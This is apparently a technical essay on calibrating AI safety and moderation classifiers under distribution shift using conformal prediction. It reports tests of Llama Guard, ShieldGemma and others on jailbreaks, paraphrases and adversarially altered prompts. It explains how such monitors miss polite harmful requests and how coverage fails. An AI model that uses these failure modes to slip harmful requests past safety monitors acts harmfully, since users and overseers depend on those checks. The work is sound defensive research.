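If the definition of harm hasn't changed and only the mix of requests has, as an operator might argue, then the arrival of polite requests for dangerous help is a covariate shift, which weighted calibration can deal with. But this assumption doesn't determine whether the definition was the injury rule or the hostility rule, because under either one the relation between request and label stays the same as the mix changes.

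Weighted calibration weights each calibration request by the frequency of that kind of request in new traffic divided by its frequency in the calibration source. If 5% of new traffic comes from U and the rest is as before, every calibration request gets a weight of 0.95. Equal weights don't change the ranking, so the threshold stays in the same place among the calibration scores. The weight for a request in U is undefined, because the calibration source contains no such requests and the formula would divide 0.05 by zero.

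The method also gives the new request a share of the total weight and places that share at an infinite score. If the request's weight is infinite, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains both labels. The method therefore does what the derivation requires when the weights are correct, but an operator usually has to estimate them by comparing features of old and new requests. If the features mostly describe tone, a polite request for dangerous help looks like the thousands of polite requests in the calibration set, and its estimated weight is close to one.

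For this reason, theorems about covariate shift exclude regions such as U. In *Multi-source conformal prediction*, Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026) combine data from several sources, such as hospitals with different patients. They assume that new inputs never fall in a region that has zero probability under every source. They consider this necessary for informative prediction without distributional assumptions, because the sources contain no information about how inputs relate to labels in such a region. Adding sources would help here only if they included polite requests for dangerous help.

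*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the same assumption for a single source. It also points out that no one can test from the data alone whether the relation between input and label has stayed the same, because the labels for new inputs are missing.

Even within the support (the region the source covers), covariate shift of unknown size is hard to handle. For numerical outcomes, the same paper proves that any method that guarantees coverage at a finite sample size, without knowing the shift or the relation between input and outcome, must include almost every possible value with probability at least 1−α. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) also finds that such guarantees make prediction sets uninformative. Both papers instead give guarantees that become accurate as the sample grows.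 A larger sample helps with an unknown shift inside the support, but it doesn't help choose between the two rules in U.

### How far rules can diverge outside the data

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) defines extrapolation uncertainty for a class of functions that might describe the relation between input and outcome. At distance δ, it is the largest possible difference between two functions from the class, at any point within δ of the support, if the functions agree everywhere on the support. The paper distinguishes this uncertainty, which remains even with unlimited data, from the uncertainty caused by a finite sample.

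The result depends entirely on the class of functions:

- For linear functions it is zero. If we know the values of a straight line on some interval, we know them everywhere.
- For functions that change by at most L per unit of distance, it is 2Lδ. Suppose harm ratings run from 0 to 1, L is 0.2, and a request is 1.5 units from the nearest familiar one. One function can then rise by 0.3 while another falls by 0.3, so they differ by up to 0.6.
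- For functions that only have to keep rising or keep falling, it is infinite, because nothing limits how steeply they continue.

If we count a disagreement between yes-or-no labels as 1 and an agreement as 0, any class that contains both the injury rule and the hostility rule has the largest possible extrapolation uncertainty in U.

The labelled data can't separate these two rules even if we assume that harm is a linear function of injury and hostility. Let injury and hostility each be 0 or 1, and let the harm score be a × injury + b × hostility. The two features are always equal in the labelled data, so every choice of a and b that adds up to 1 fits perfectly, including the injury rule (a = 1, b = 0) and the hostility rule (a = 0, b = 1). Shen and Meinshausen's result for linear functions doesn't apply here because it assumes data that spread out in all directions, and these data lie along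 a single line.

Engression, the method they propose, uses noise to learn about values just outside the support. It assumes that the noise is added to the input before the function is applied, not to the outcome afterwards. Suppose the calibration comments have hostility levels up to 5, but moderators sometimes misread a comment as one level more hostile than it is. Some ratings of level 5 comments then reflect how moderators would judge a comment at level 6. If ratings always rise with hostility, the spread of ratings near level 5 contains information about how moderators would rate comments just above it.

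Shen and Meinshausen tried this on air quality data, training on the lowest quarter of readings for one pollutant to predict another. Beyond that range, ordinary regression's predictions scattered widely, while engression's stayed accurate for some distance. Both methods used the same network designs, but engression combines the assumption about noise with a model of the whole distribution of outcomes, not only their average. They argue that successful extrapolation needs both the assumption and the model. Engression would not help with U, because misreading a hostile request as slightly less hostile doesn't show how moderators would label a polite request for help hurting someone.

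### Can we dismiss rival rules as absurd?

Countless rules fit any set of labelled data, and most of them are silly. In the AXRP interview, Filan gives the example of a rule that matches all of someone's past preferences but reverses when the Bitcoin blockchain passes a certain length. The blockchain is a public record of transactions that reaches a new length almost every day. A similar rule for harm could make every request labelled safe today harmful next week. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", defined roughly as green until a certain date and blue afterwards, raises the same problem.

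This is a serious objection to the derivation. If prediction sets also had to reach 90% coverage under the blockchain rule, at least 80% of the sets across all requests, not just those in U, would have to contain both labels. Nobody could use such a classifier. We obviously dismiss the blockchain rule, so we need a reason not to dismiss the hostility rule too.

Armstrong accepts that the number of possible extrapolations is huge and growing, but thinks the number of useful ones is not. He would ignore a sudden reversal unless something in a person's behaviour suggested it. He first suggests that odd rules cancel out when we average over them. Filan objects that the average of a preference and its exact opposite is indifference. Armstrong replies that a reversal is no more plausible than many other sudden changes, such as caring twice as much, and compares the problem to induction in science.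 Filan concludes that the method needs a prior, a judgement made before seeing the data about how plausible each rule is.

Armstrong names several sources for such a prior. The prior could favor simple rules, though he doesn't want to rely too much on simplicity. Other human values don't suddenly reverse, so it would be surprising if one did. People also have preferences about their own preferences, and most would say they don't want their values to depend on the blockchain. He adds that using what people say as evidence of their values also requires assumptions.

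These are good reasons to dismiss the blockchain rule, but none of them comes from the calibration labels. The operator has already dismissed it by assuming exchangeability, which rules out a reversal between calibration and test examples. This assumption is often reasonable for ordinary requests from one week to the next. It is false for requests in U, which never occur in the calibration set, so it gives no reason to reject either rule there.

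A preference for simple rules could even lead a classifier to learn the wrong one. Hostile words are easier to detect than the consequences of an answer, just as green is easier to detect than a cow. Franklin and colleagues warn that classifiers tend to find the simplest difference between two sets of examples.

If the operator is willing to put a number on the plausibility of each rule, the number of two-label sets can fall. Let p be the probability that the injury rule is right, and suppose that each single-label set in U contains the label from that rule. To reach 90% coverage averaged over both rules, the share of sets with both labels must be at least (0.9 − p)/(1 − p) when p is below 0.9:

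| Probability of the injury rule | Sets in U that need both labels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% or more | none |

An operator who is 90% sure of the injury rule can therefore use single labels throughout U. But the resulting 90% is only as reliable as the operator's judgement. If the hostility rule is right, coverage in U is zero.

It is reasonable to dismiss a rule when evidence from outside the labelled data counts against it. A platform's written policy may state that tone doesn't matter. People may also agree that the new feature is irrelevant. In Armstrong's example, a car painted a new colour is still a car. Similarly, if a chatbot starts to receive requests in a different font, an operator can safely assume that the font doesn't affect whether they are harmful.

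An operator can also use unlabelled requests to find out which differences between rules matter in practice. Armstrong describes a simple image task in which a zero above another zero is labelled "zero" and a one above another one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any of hundreds of strokes. If new images show a zero above a one, what matters is whether the label follows the top or the bottom digit. Similarly, if the logs contain polite questions about hurting people, the operator can tell, even before anyone labels them, that a rule based on tone and a rule based on danger would give different labels. If two rules differ only on requests that nobody sends, the operator doesn't need to choose between them.

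Knowledge of the subject sometimes lets us extend "harmful" labels beyond the calibration data, but not "safe" ones. For example, we can reasonably assume that giving someone more of a poison is at least as harmful as giving them less. If the largest dose in the calibration data is labeled "harmful", requests about larger doses are harmful too. But if it is labeled "safe", the assumption doesn't determine how much larger a dose has to be before the label changes.

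## Four moderation models tested on shifted prompts

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted calibration, which can correct the threshold for a covariate shift without new labels when the calibration source contains every kind of new prompt. Tests on real classifiers show how much the correction depends on these conditions.

### Weighting the calibration scores

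The method gives every input x a weight, called a density ratio:

w(x) = (frequency of x among new inputs) / (frequency of x in the calibration source).

For a new input x and calibration inputs x₁ to xₙ, the i-th calibration score gets the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum, is assigned to a score of infinity, which stands in for the new input's unknown score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 1−α. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

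Suppose two thirds of the prompts in the calibration source are in standard English and one third in slang, and new traffic has the opposite proportions. Standard prompts then have a weight of 0.5 and slang prompts a weight of 2. The table adds up the shares for five calibration prompts.

| Calibration score | Kind of prompt | Weight | Running total, no weights | Running total, new standard prompt | Running total, new slang prompt |
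|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | standard | 0.5 | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| 0.10 | standard | 0.5 | 33% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.20 | standard | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.40 | slang | 2 | 67% | 58% | 47% |
| 0.70 | slang | 2 | 83% | 92% | 73% |
| Infinity | the new prompt | 0.5 or 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a coverage target of 50%, the threshold is 0.20 without weights. With weights, it is 0.40 for a new standard prompt and 0.70 for a new slang prompt. The threshold rises because the weights make slang count for more, and the classifier does worse on slang. At a target of 80%, the threshold for a new slang prompt is infinite, because the weights on the five calibration scores add up to only 73%.

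If we know all six examples but not which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability. Under this covariate shift, each slang prompt is four times as likely to be new as each standard prompt. The shares in the formula are these probabilities, which is why the weighted threshold covers the new score with probability at least 1−α.

The guarantee requires the true density ratio only up to a constant factor, which cancels. It doesn't apply to inputs outside the support of the calibration source, such as the requests on which the injury rule and the hostility rule disagree.

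Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test data with weights they had chosen, so they knew the ratio exactly. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the original test data but only 82.2% of the shifted data. Using the correct weights raised coverage of the shifted data to 90.8%.

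Weighting made coverage vary more from trial to trial, because unequal weights make the calibration set effectively smaller. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, this is 5.5²/8.75, so the five prompts count as about 3.5 equally weighted ones.

### Coverage on paraphrases and jailbreaks

An operator rarely knows the density ratio, but can estimate it by training a second model to distinguish old prompts from new ones. If that model was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a prompt a 75% probability of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3. This method requires new prompts but no labels for them.

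Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four moderation models. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers with 86 million parameters each, which Leong trained further on labelled prompts. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, used as released. Leong computed each model's threshold from 300 calibration prompts at a 90% target, then measured coverage on 200 prompts from each of three shifted collections:

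- Paraphrases of harmful prompts, written by GPT-4o.
- Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules, from public collections.
- Harmful prompts that an automated procedure had altered to mislead a classifier.

The table gives the coverage before the shift and on each collection, with the coverage after reweighting in brackets.

| Classifier | Before the shift | Paraphrases | Jailbreaks | Altered prompts |
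|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% (78.5%) | 82.5% (98.5%) | 58.5% (60.5%) |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% (37%) | 79% (81%) | 90% (90%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% (19%) | 54% (56%) | 63% (73%) |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% (19.5%) | 69% (76.5%) | 47% (53%) |

Coverage on paraphrases fell by 51.5 percentage points for both small classifiers, 71.5 for Llama Guard and 72.5 for ShieldGemma. Reweighting recovered most of the lost coverage for DeBERTa and almost none for the other three.

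### Why the weights had no effect

Leong estimated the ratios from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a prompt. The embeddings have 768 entries for the small classifiers and 3,584 or 4,096 for the large ones. For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the second model separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt an almost zero probability of being new, so every estimated ratio was also almost zero.

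Leong limited the ratios to between 0.1 and 10 to avoid extreme weights, which gave all 300 calibration prompts the same weight of 0.1 and left the calibration scores unchanged. The effective sample size was therefore 300, which is normally a good sign but here meant that the correction had failed. For DeBERTa on paraphrases, the weights differed and the effective sample size was 46.

The small gains in the other three rows come at least partly from a shortcut. Leong gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1 instead of its estimated ratio. Each new prompt therefore counted as much as ten calibration prompts, which raised the threshold from about the 90th percentile of the calibration scores to the 93rd.

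The original formula would probably have produced sets containing both labels instead. With perfect separation, a new prompt would probably get the maximum weight of 10, while the 300 calibration prompts together have a weight of 30. The new prompt's share would be 10/40, or 25%, which is more than the allowed 10%, so the threshold would be infinite. Sets with both labels are uninformative, but they would have shown the operator that the calibration prompts were no guide to the new ones.

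When embeddings have more entries than there are prompts, a simple model can often separate two random groups perfectly, so perfect separation doesn't prove that two collections differ. Leong checked this by randomly splitting unshifted prompts into pretend old and new groups. With Text-Moderation's embeddings, the second model sorted 94% of its training prompts correctly but did little better than chance on prompts it hadn't seen. DeBERTa's embeddings are equally long, yet its weights stayed nearly equal in the same check, as they should without a shift, so the length of the embeddings can't be the whole explanation. Leong didn't run the check on the two large models.

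Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made the separation imperfect. Reweighting then raised coverage on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The correction failed again for ShieldGemma with 64 numbers and for both models with 128. Leong measured this improvement only on jailbreaks.

### Safe calibration prompts and harmful test prompts

All the calibration prompts were safe and all the shifted prompts were labelled harmful. Leong acknowledges that the drop in coverage therefore mixes a change in the prompts with a change in the labels.

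A threshold calibrated on safe prompts can lead to a miss on a harmful prompt even when the classifier strongly prefers the correct label. Suppose 90% of the safe calibration prompts have harm scores of at most 0.05. The threshold is then about 0.05, and a set can include "harmful" only if the harm score is at least 0.95. A harmful prompt with a score of 0.90 gets an empty set, which counts as a miss, because its nonconformity scores of 0.10 for "harmful" and 0.90 for "safe" both exceed the threshold. Leong's system abstains on empty sets, so a person could still review the prompt.

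Leong didn't measure set sizes, so the figures don't show how many misses were empty sets and how many were the set {safe}. They also don't show how much larger the sets became where reweighting improved coverage.

The label change is also a deeper problem for the reweighting. If a prompt's text determines whether it is harmful, no prompt can belong to both the safe calibration set and the harmful test set. The true density ratio is then zero for every calibration prompt, and perfect separation is correct. Compression makes the two groups overlap by discarding detail, so the safe prompts that look most like harmful ones get most of the weight. The threshold then rises because these prompts probably have higher harm scores. This can improve coverage, but the guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues doesn't apply.

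GPT-4o sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, and its refusal went into the collection with the label "harmful". Leong estimates from a manual review that this happened in 14% to 20% of cases. A classifier that correctly rates a refusal as safe is therefore counted as missing a harmful prompt. Refusals could explain up to about 20 percentage points of the drop in coverage, but not all of it.

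Leong describes the weighting as a heuristic without a coverage guarantee. The code limited the ratios, set the new prompt's weight to a fixed value, and didn't correct for unequal numbers of old and new prompts. It also used the largest calibration score where the formula requires an infinite threshold.

The failure of the ratio estimates is the most reliable result because it doesn't depend on the labels. An operator who reweights should check that the weights differ, and that the second model can also tell old prompts from new ones when it hasn't seen them before. The coverage figures show that a threshold set on safe prompts can fail badly on harmful ones, but they don't isolate the effect of paraphrasing. Isolating it would require measuring coverage on the same harmful prompts before GPT-4o rewrote them, with harmful examples in the calibration set. The changed labels are unlikely to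 be the only cause of the poor coverage, since Text-Moderation covered 90% of the altered prompts, which were also all harmful.

### When almost every set is empty

Some failures are easy to see without labels. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) used six language models to sort network traffic into five categories, including normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks. Li trained and calibrated each model on one dataset and tested it on 2,000 examples from another, then swapped the datasets and repeated the process.

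In all 12 tests, no prediction set contained the correct label, and 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. The models had been almost certain about familiar traffic, so their thresholds admitted only labels with extremely high probabilities. One model's threshold required a probability of at least 98.8%, but the highest probability the model gave any correct label on the new traffic was 86.6%.

Empty sets count as errors, so under exchangeability their share can't exceed the allowed error rate, apart from random variation. An operator who sees almost only empty sets therefore knows, without labelling any examples, that something has changed.

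An operator can't tell from the warning how bad the classifier's own predictions are. In Li's tests, the classifier's top label was correct on anywhere from 0.6% to 78% of examples, and nearly all sets were empty at both extremes. The operator would need some labeled examples to know whether to recalibrate the model or replace it.

Empty sets appear only if the classifier becomes less confident on the new inputs. Li's models became less confident, but the tone-based classifier stays confident on polite requests for help with hurting someone, so it would not produce empty sets as a warning.

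### When false alarms double

A phishing filter can fail less visibly. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, used conformal prediction to limit how often a filter flags legitimate email. They calibrated only on legitimate messages. For a new message, they computed

p = (1 + number of calibration messages that look at least as suspicious) / (n + 1),

and flagged the message if p was at most the target false-positive rate. With 99 calibration messages and a 1% target, the filter flags a message only if it looks more suspicious than all 99.

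This guarantee covers only legitimate mail. It doesn't depend on any assumption about phishing messages, so new phishing techniques can't invalidate it, but it doesn't ensure that the filter catches any phishing messages. Leong's calibration set also contained only safe examples, but Leong measured coverage on harmful prompts, for which such a set provides no guarantee.

Bista and colleagues tested three scoring models with 2,000 calibration messages and a 1% target. When the test messages came from the same mix of sources, the false-positive rate was 0.6% for BERT, 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.1% for GPT-4o. With a threshold tuned on validation data in the usual way, Claude's false-positive rate was 4%.

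With the stricter thresholds, the models also catch less phishing and spam. Claude's detection rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, and GPT-4o's from 88.7% to 56.4%. Claude returned only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, which left many messages tied and meant the threshold could move only in large steps. For GPT-4o, the next looser step would have missed the 1% target, and the step that met it was far stricter than necessary. Bista and colleagues say they would reject such a filter. When they averaged three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness, its scores became more fine-grained and the detection rate rose to 73.2%.

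They then calibrated on legitimate mail from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and tested on 801 legitimate messages from SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters. BERT's false-positive rate was 2.1%, more than twice the target. It wrongly flagged about 17 messages, compared with about 9 when both calibration and test messages came from SpamAssassin. When they calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both tests.

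For a filter that handles 10,000 legitimate messages a day, an increase in the false alarm rate from 1% to 2.1% means 210 false alarms instead of 100. The filter otherwise works normally, and an increase in phishing could also raise the number of flagged messages, so the operator learns the cause only when reviewers check the flagged messages. Both this shift and Li's broke exchangeability, but only Li's produced an obvious warning.

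Bista and colleagues also give a bound like the one in *C-GRPO*. The false-positive rate can exceed its target by at most the total variation distance between the old and new legitimate mail. A simple text classifier identified a message's source with 97.7% accuracy, which suggests that the distance between sources is large and that the bound would allow almost any false-positive rate.

### A guarantee for any known distribution

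Weighted conformal prediction is a special case of a general result that Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. Conformal prediction can reach its target coverage for any joint distribution of calibration and test examples that has a probability density, even if the examples depend on each other and their distribution changes at every step.

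The proof again imagines that we know all the examples but not their order. Let f be the joint density of the whole sequence. The probability that a particular example z is the new one is

(sum of f over all orderings in which z comes last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

These probabilities replace the shares in the weighted method. If the examples are exchangeable, f is the same for every ordering, so each example gets an equal share. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the formula reduces to the density ratios above.

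Nobody can use the general formula directly. Five calibration examples and a new one have 720 possible orderings, and 100 examples have more than 10¹⁵⁷. The operator also has to know f, which for a safety classifier includes how harm labels extend to new kinds of prompts. That information is missing when two definitions of harm agree on all the calibration data.

The result is useful when the shift comes from a system's own choices. Prinster and colleagues studied algorithms that choose which protein to test next based on earlier results. The algorithm's selection probabilities are known, and the unknown relation between protein and test result cancels out of the formula. The researchers shortened the calculation by using only the last few selection steps. Their method kept coverage at the target in experiments where ordinary conformal prediction fell short, although some of the new method's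 intervals were infinitely wide.

A simple case of this arises in content moderation when an operator sends every prompt with a high harm score to annotators, but only a random tenth of the rest. The calibration set then contains too many high-scoring prompts, by a known amount. Giving the other prompts ten times the weight corrects the imbalance exactly, without a second model or embeddings. But this corrects only for the operator's own sampling, not for future changes in how users phrase their prompts, which the operator doesn't know.

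### Adapting without labels

Some methods adjust prediction sets to an unknown shift by using the classifier's own uncertainty. In Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, the measure of uncertainty is entropy. For one input it is

h = −Σ p_y ln p_y,

where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to label y. Entropy is zero if the classifier is certain and highest if it considers all labels equally likely.

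The method computes the classifier's entropy on every new input and, for a 90% target, takes the 90th percentile, u. It then multiplies all label probabilities by u, or leaves them unchanged if u is below 1, before comparing them with the old threshold. For example, if a label originally needed a probability of at least 10% to enter the set and u is 2, it now needs only 5%, so the sets grow. A stronger version multiplies by u², which would lower the minimum to 2.5%. Kasa and colleagues also tested a variant that keeps adjusting the classifier during use to lower its entropy on the new inputs.

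They used image classifiers with a 90% target. The table compares ordinary conformal prediction with the u² version, with and without adjusting the classifier:

| New images | Ordinary coverage | With u² | With u² and an adjusted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same kinds of objects (ImageNet-V2) | 81% | 91% | 91% |
| Drawings and other depictions (ImageNet-R) | 50% | 72% | 80% |
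| Photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 3% | 27% | 30% |

On the new photographs, the average set grew from 2.5 labels to 7.6 with u², and to 8.7 when the classifier was also adjusted. Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that their methods have no coverage guarantee. The methods rely on a classifier's entropy rising enough to make up for its loss of accuracy. This worked for moderate shifts, but on the misleading photographs the sets still missed the correct label at least 70% of the time.

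This scaling has no effect on a safety classifier with two labels. The highest entropy such a classifier can reach is ln 2, or about 0.69, so u never exceeds 1 and the probabilities stay the same. A classifier with a dozen types of harm can reach an entropy of about 2.5, so the scaling could enlarge its sets. For two labels, an operator would need a different scaling rule and some labelled examples of real shifts to choose it.

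No entropy-based scaling rule would help with the tone-based classifier. It gives a polite request for help hurting someone a harm score of 0.03, which has an entropy of about 0.13, the same as for any harmless request with that score. The variant that lowers entropy during use could even make the classifier more confident that polite harmful requests are safe.

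## Guarantees over several known sources or a bounded shift

An operator who doesn't know how new prompts will differ from old ones can choose a family of possible distributions and require coverage under each one. The family might be a few sources that have already supplied labelled data, or every distribution within some distance of the calibration data. The guarantee holds only if the new prompts come from a distribution in the family.

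### A union of prediction sets

*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) studies models trained on data from several sources, such as hospitals, and then applied to a new case whose source is unknown. Pooling the calibration data guarantees coverage only for the pool's mix of sources, so the prediction sets could omit the correct label for every prompt from a moderation team that supplied a tenth of the data.

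Their method computes a p-value p_k(y) for each source k and each possible label y. It uses the same formula as the phishing filter of Bista and colleagues, but with only source k's calibration scores. Keeping every label with p_k(y) above α gives the ordinary prediction set for source k. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, a label is kept when at least ten calibration scores are at least as high as the label's score, which means the label's score is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score.

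The combined method, called max-p aggregation, keeps a label if its largest p-value exceeds α. This happens exactly when at least one source's p-value exceeds α, so the result is the union of the sets for the individual sources. The proof of coverage takes two steps:

1. If the new input comes from source k, the true label's p-value for that source is at most α with probability at most α, by the ranking argument for ordinary conformal prediction.
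2. The largest p-value can be at most α only if source k's p-value is too, so the union misses the true label with probability at most α.

Coverage also holds for any mixture of the sources. If 70% of new prompts come from one team and 30% from another, overall coverage is 0.7 times the first team's coverage plus 0.3 times the second's. Each team's coverage is at least 90%, so overall coverage is too. The sources can differ in their inputs and in how they label the same input.

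If one source has too few calibration examples for a finite threshold, its prediction set includes every label for every input. Because the source of a new input is unknown, the method takes the union over all sources, so the final set also includes every label and is useless.

### Smaller sets from a shared score

If each source has its own classifier, the sets for different sources may overlap little and their union may be large. Yang and Jin reduce the overlap problem by giving all sources one score, built from

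h(x, y) = λ₁(x) P₁(y | x) + … + λ_K(x) P_K(y | x),

where P_k(y | x) is the probability that a classifier trained on source k gives to label y, and λ_k(x) is a weight that depends on the input. The nonconformity score is −h(x, y), so labels with a high weighted probability fit well.

The weights come from an optimisation problem. For a given input, Yang and Jin seek the smallest set of labels with probability at least 1−α under every source. They prove that, with the right weights and apart from ties, this set consists of the labels for which h exceeds 1. A source gets a positive weight only if the set's coverage at that input is exactly 1−α under that source, so sources with higher coverage don't affect the set.

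With a shared score, the sets for different sources differ only in their thresholds. The set with the highest threshold contains all the others, so the union is just that set. The algorithm estimates the weights and probabilities from training data, but errors in these estimates affect only the size of the sets, because the calibration step still guarantees coverage.

In a simulation with three sources, six labels and 2,000 examples per source, the learned score made the sets 34% smaller on average than a union of ordinary single-source sets. In a similar simulation with numerical outcomes, it made the intervals about 22% narrower. Both methods kept coverage at or near the 90% target on the worst-covered source, while sets calibrated on a single source fell well short of it.

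Yang and Jin found the same pattern on real data. One test used satellite images of 62 types of land use from six regions. Sets calibrated on data-rich regions such as the Americas covered too few images from elsewhere, but the learned sets had close to 90% coverage in the worst-covered region. In another test, which predicted wealth from satellite images, sets calibrated on only urban or only rural areas had coverage as low as about 60% in the other type of area.

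### Two teams with different definitions of harm

Suppose team A follows the injury rule and team B follows the hostility rule. Both have labelled polite requests for help with hurting someone, and each has trained its own classifier. A new request of this kind might get these p-values:

| Label | Team A | Team B | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| safe | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

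At α = 0.1, team A's set is {harmful}, team B's is {safe}, and the union contains both labels. The operator can see that someone needs to decide which definition applies to the request. A hostile request for help hurting someone would probably get only {harmful}, because the teams agree about it.

A learned score can't remove the second label for requests on which the teams disagree. As in the derivation for two rival rules, any method with 90% coverage under both definitions must return both labels for at least 80% of these requests.

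However, max-p aggregation guarantees coverage averaged over all of a team's requests, not for any particular kind of request. Suppose both teams use a classifier that judges tone, and polite requests for help with hurting someone make up 5% of each team's data. For team A, the correct label for these requests has a nonconformity score of 0.97, but the requests are too few to raise its 90% threshold to that level. Both teams' sets for these requests can then be {safe}, even though team A still reaches its coverage target.

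An operator who wants coverage specifically for these requests can treat each team's requests of this kind as a separate source. Each team then needs enough labelled examples of them to set a threshold. If the operator can recognise these requests automatically, it makes sense to apply the extra thresholds only to them, so that other requests don't get larger sets.

If neither team has labelled such a request, the method cannot detect their disagreement, and the union may be just {safe}. The operator chooses the list of sources, and calibration data can show that two of them differ but not that the list lacks a definition or a kind of request that will matter later.

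### Choosing the best source for each input

A union of sets can be wasteful if the sources agree about labels and differ only in their inputs. Hore and colleagues avoid it by using the source with the most relevant data for each new input:

1. Add a small amount of random noise to the new input's features.
2. For each source, measure how densely its training examples surround the resulting point, and select the source with the highest density.
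3. Compute a threshold from that source's calibration examples, giving more weight to those near the point.

Localisation sets the threshold for a new input using calibration examples from a randomly chosen neighbourhood around it. If one moderation team mostly handles medical questions and another mostly handles weapons questions, the threshold for a new medical question will usually come from the first team's medical examples. No informative method can guarantee coverage at every exact input, but the random noise in choosing the neighbourhood allows a guarantee for that neighbourhood.

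New inputs don't have to be a mixture of the sources, so prompts that are rare in every source can become common, as long as at least one source contains prompts like them. But the guarantee is only approximate, and coverage can fall below the target if the neighbourhoods are too wide or if new inputs often land where every source has little data. Narrower neighbourhoods reduce the first problem but contain fewer calibration examples, which can lead to larger sets.

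Hore and colleagues simulated ten sources and test inputs that were not a mixture of them. Their method's coverage stayed near the 90% target, while max-p aggregation of localised p-values covered almost 100% with much longer intervals. On satellite images from five regions, localisation reached 88.6% coverage with a median set size of about seven labels out of 62, though coverage was lower in Asia and Europe than in the other regions.

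These gains depend on every source having the same relation between input and label, which is a stronger assumption than Yang and Jin's. The two teams above violate this assumption. If polite requests for help with hurting someone make up 5% of team A's data and 1% of team B's, localisation will usually select team A and return {harmful}. Team B's definition then has no effect on the set. Localisation therefore suits combining logs labelled under one policy, while max-p aggregation also works for logs labelled under different policies.

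### How much coverage a shift can cost

The methods above need labelled data from every source. An operator who has only one source and expects it to change can use a bound on the size of the change to bound the loss of coverage. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove such a bound for any joint distribution of the data.

The operator gives each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, for instance according to its age. The new example has a weight of 1. The calculation of the threshold is otherwise the same as for density-ratio weights. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the original sequence of examples and the same sequence with the new example and the i-th one swapped. Then

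loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

If the examples are exchangeable, swapping two of them does not change their joint distribution, so every distance dᵢ is zero and no coverage is lost, whatever the weights. If the examples are independent but their distribution changes, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example.

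Suppose the distribution of prompts in a log drifts by at most 0.0002 in total variation with each new prompt. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration prompts, the bound allows a coverage loss of up to 20 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees only 70% coverage. If each prompt instead has 99% of the weight of the next one, the possible loss is about 4 points. This weighting reduces the effective sample size, because old prompts contribute little to the threshold.

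The bound also covers abrupt changes in how prompts are labelled. Suppose a platform rewrites its harm policy but keeps adding newly labelled prompts to the calibration set. With the same weights, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99^k after k prompts under the new policy, or 37% after 100 prompts and 5% after 300. Without new labels, the old policy would continue to determine the threshold.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights on 3,444 records of electricity use and prices in two Australian states, predicting the amount of electricity transferred between the states. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes, and giving recent records more weight raised coverage to 89.0%. Giving recent records more weight in training as well raised it to 89.3% and made the intervals narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction. When the researchers shuffled the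 records to remove the drift, every method covered about 90% of outcomes.

A tighter version of the bound uses only the nonconformity scores. If users start asking about a new topic that the classifier handles as well as the old ones, the prompts may change a lot while the scores barely change. An operator can't calculate either bound from old data alone, since the distances depend on new examples and their labels. Barber and colleagues therefore recommend choosing weights from prior knowledge, such as an expectation of gradual drift. They also note that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new data don't resemble the old.

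### Raising the threshold in advance

An operator can enlarge the prediction sets beforehand instead of accepting a loss of coverage. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) construct sets that keep their coverage for every distribution within a chosen radius of the calibration distribution. They showed why this might be necessary by changing how often different inputs appeared in the test data of nine datasets. Ordinary 95% intervals often covered less than 95% of outcomes, even when the change was small.

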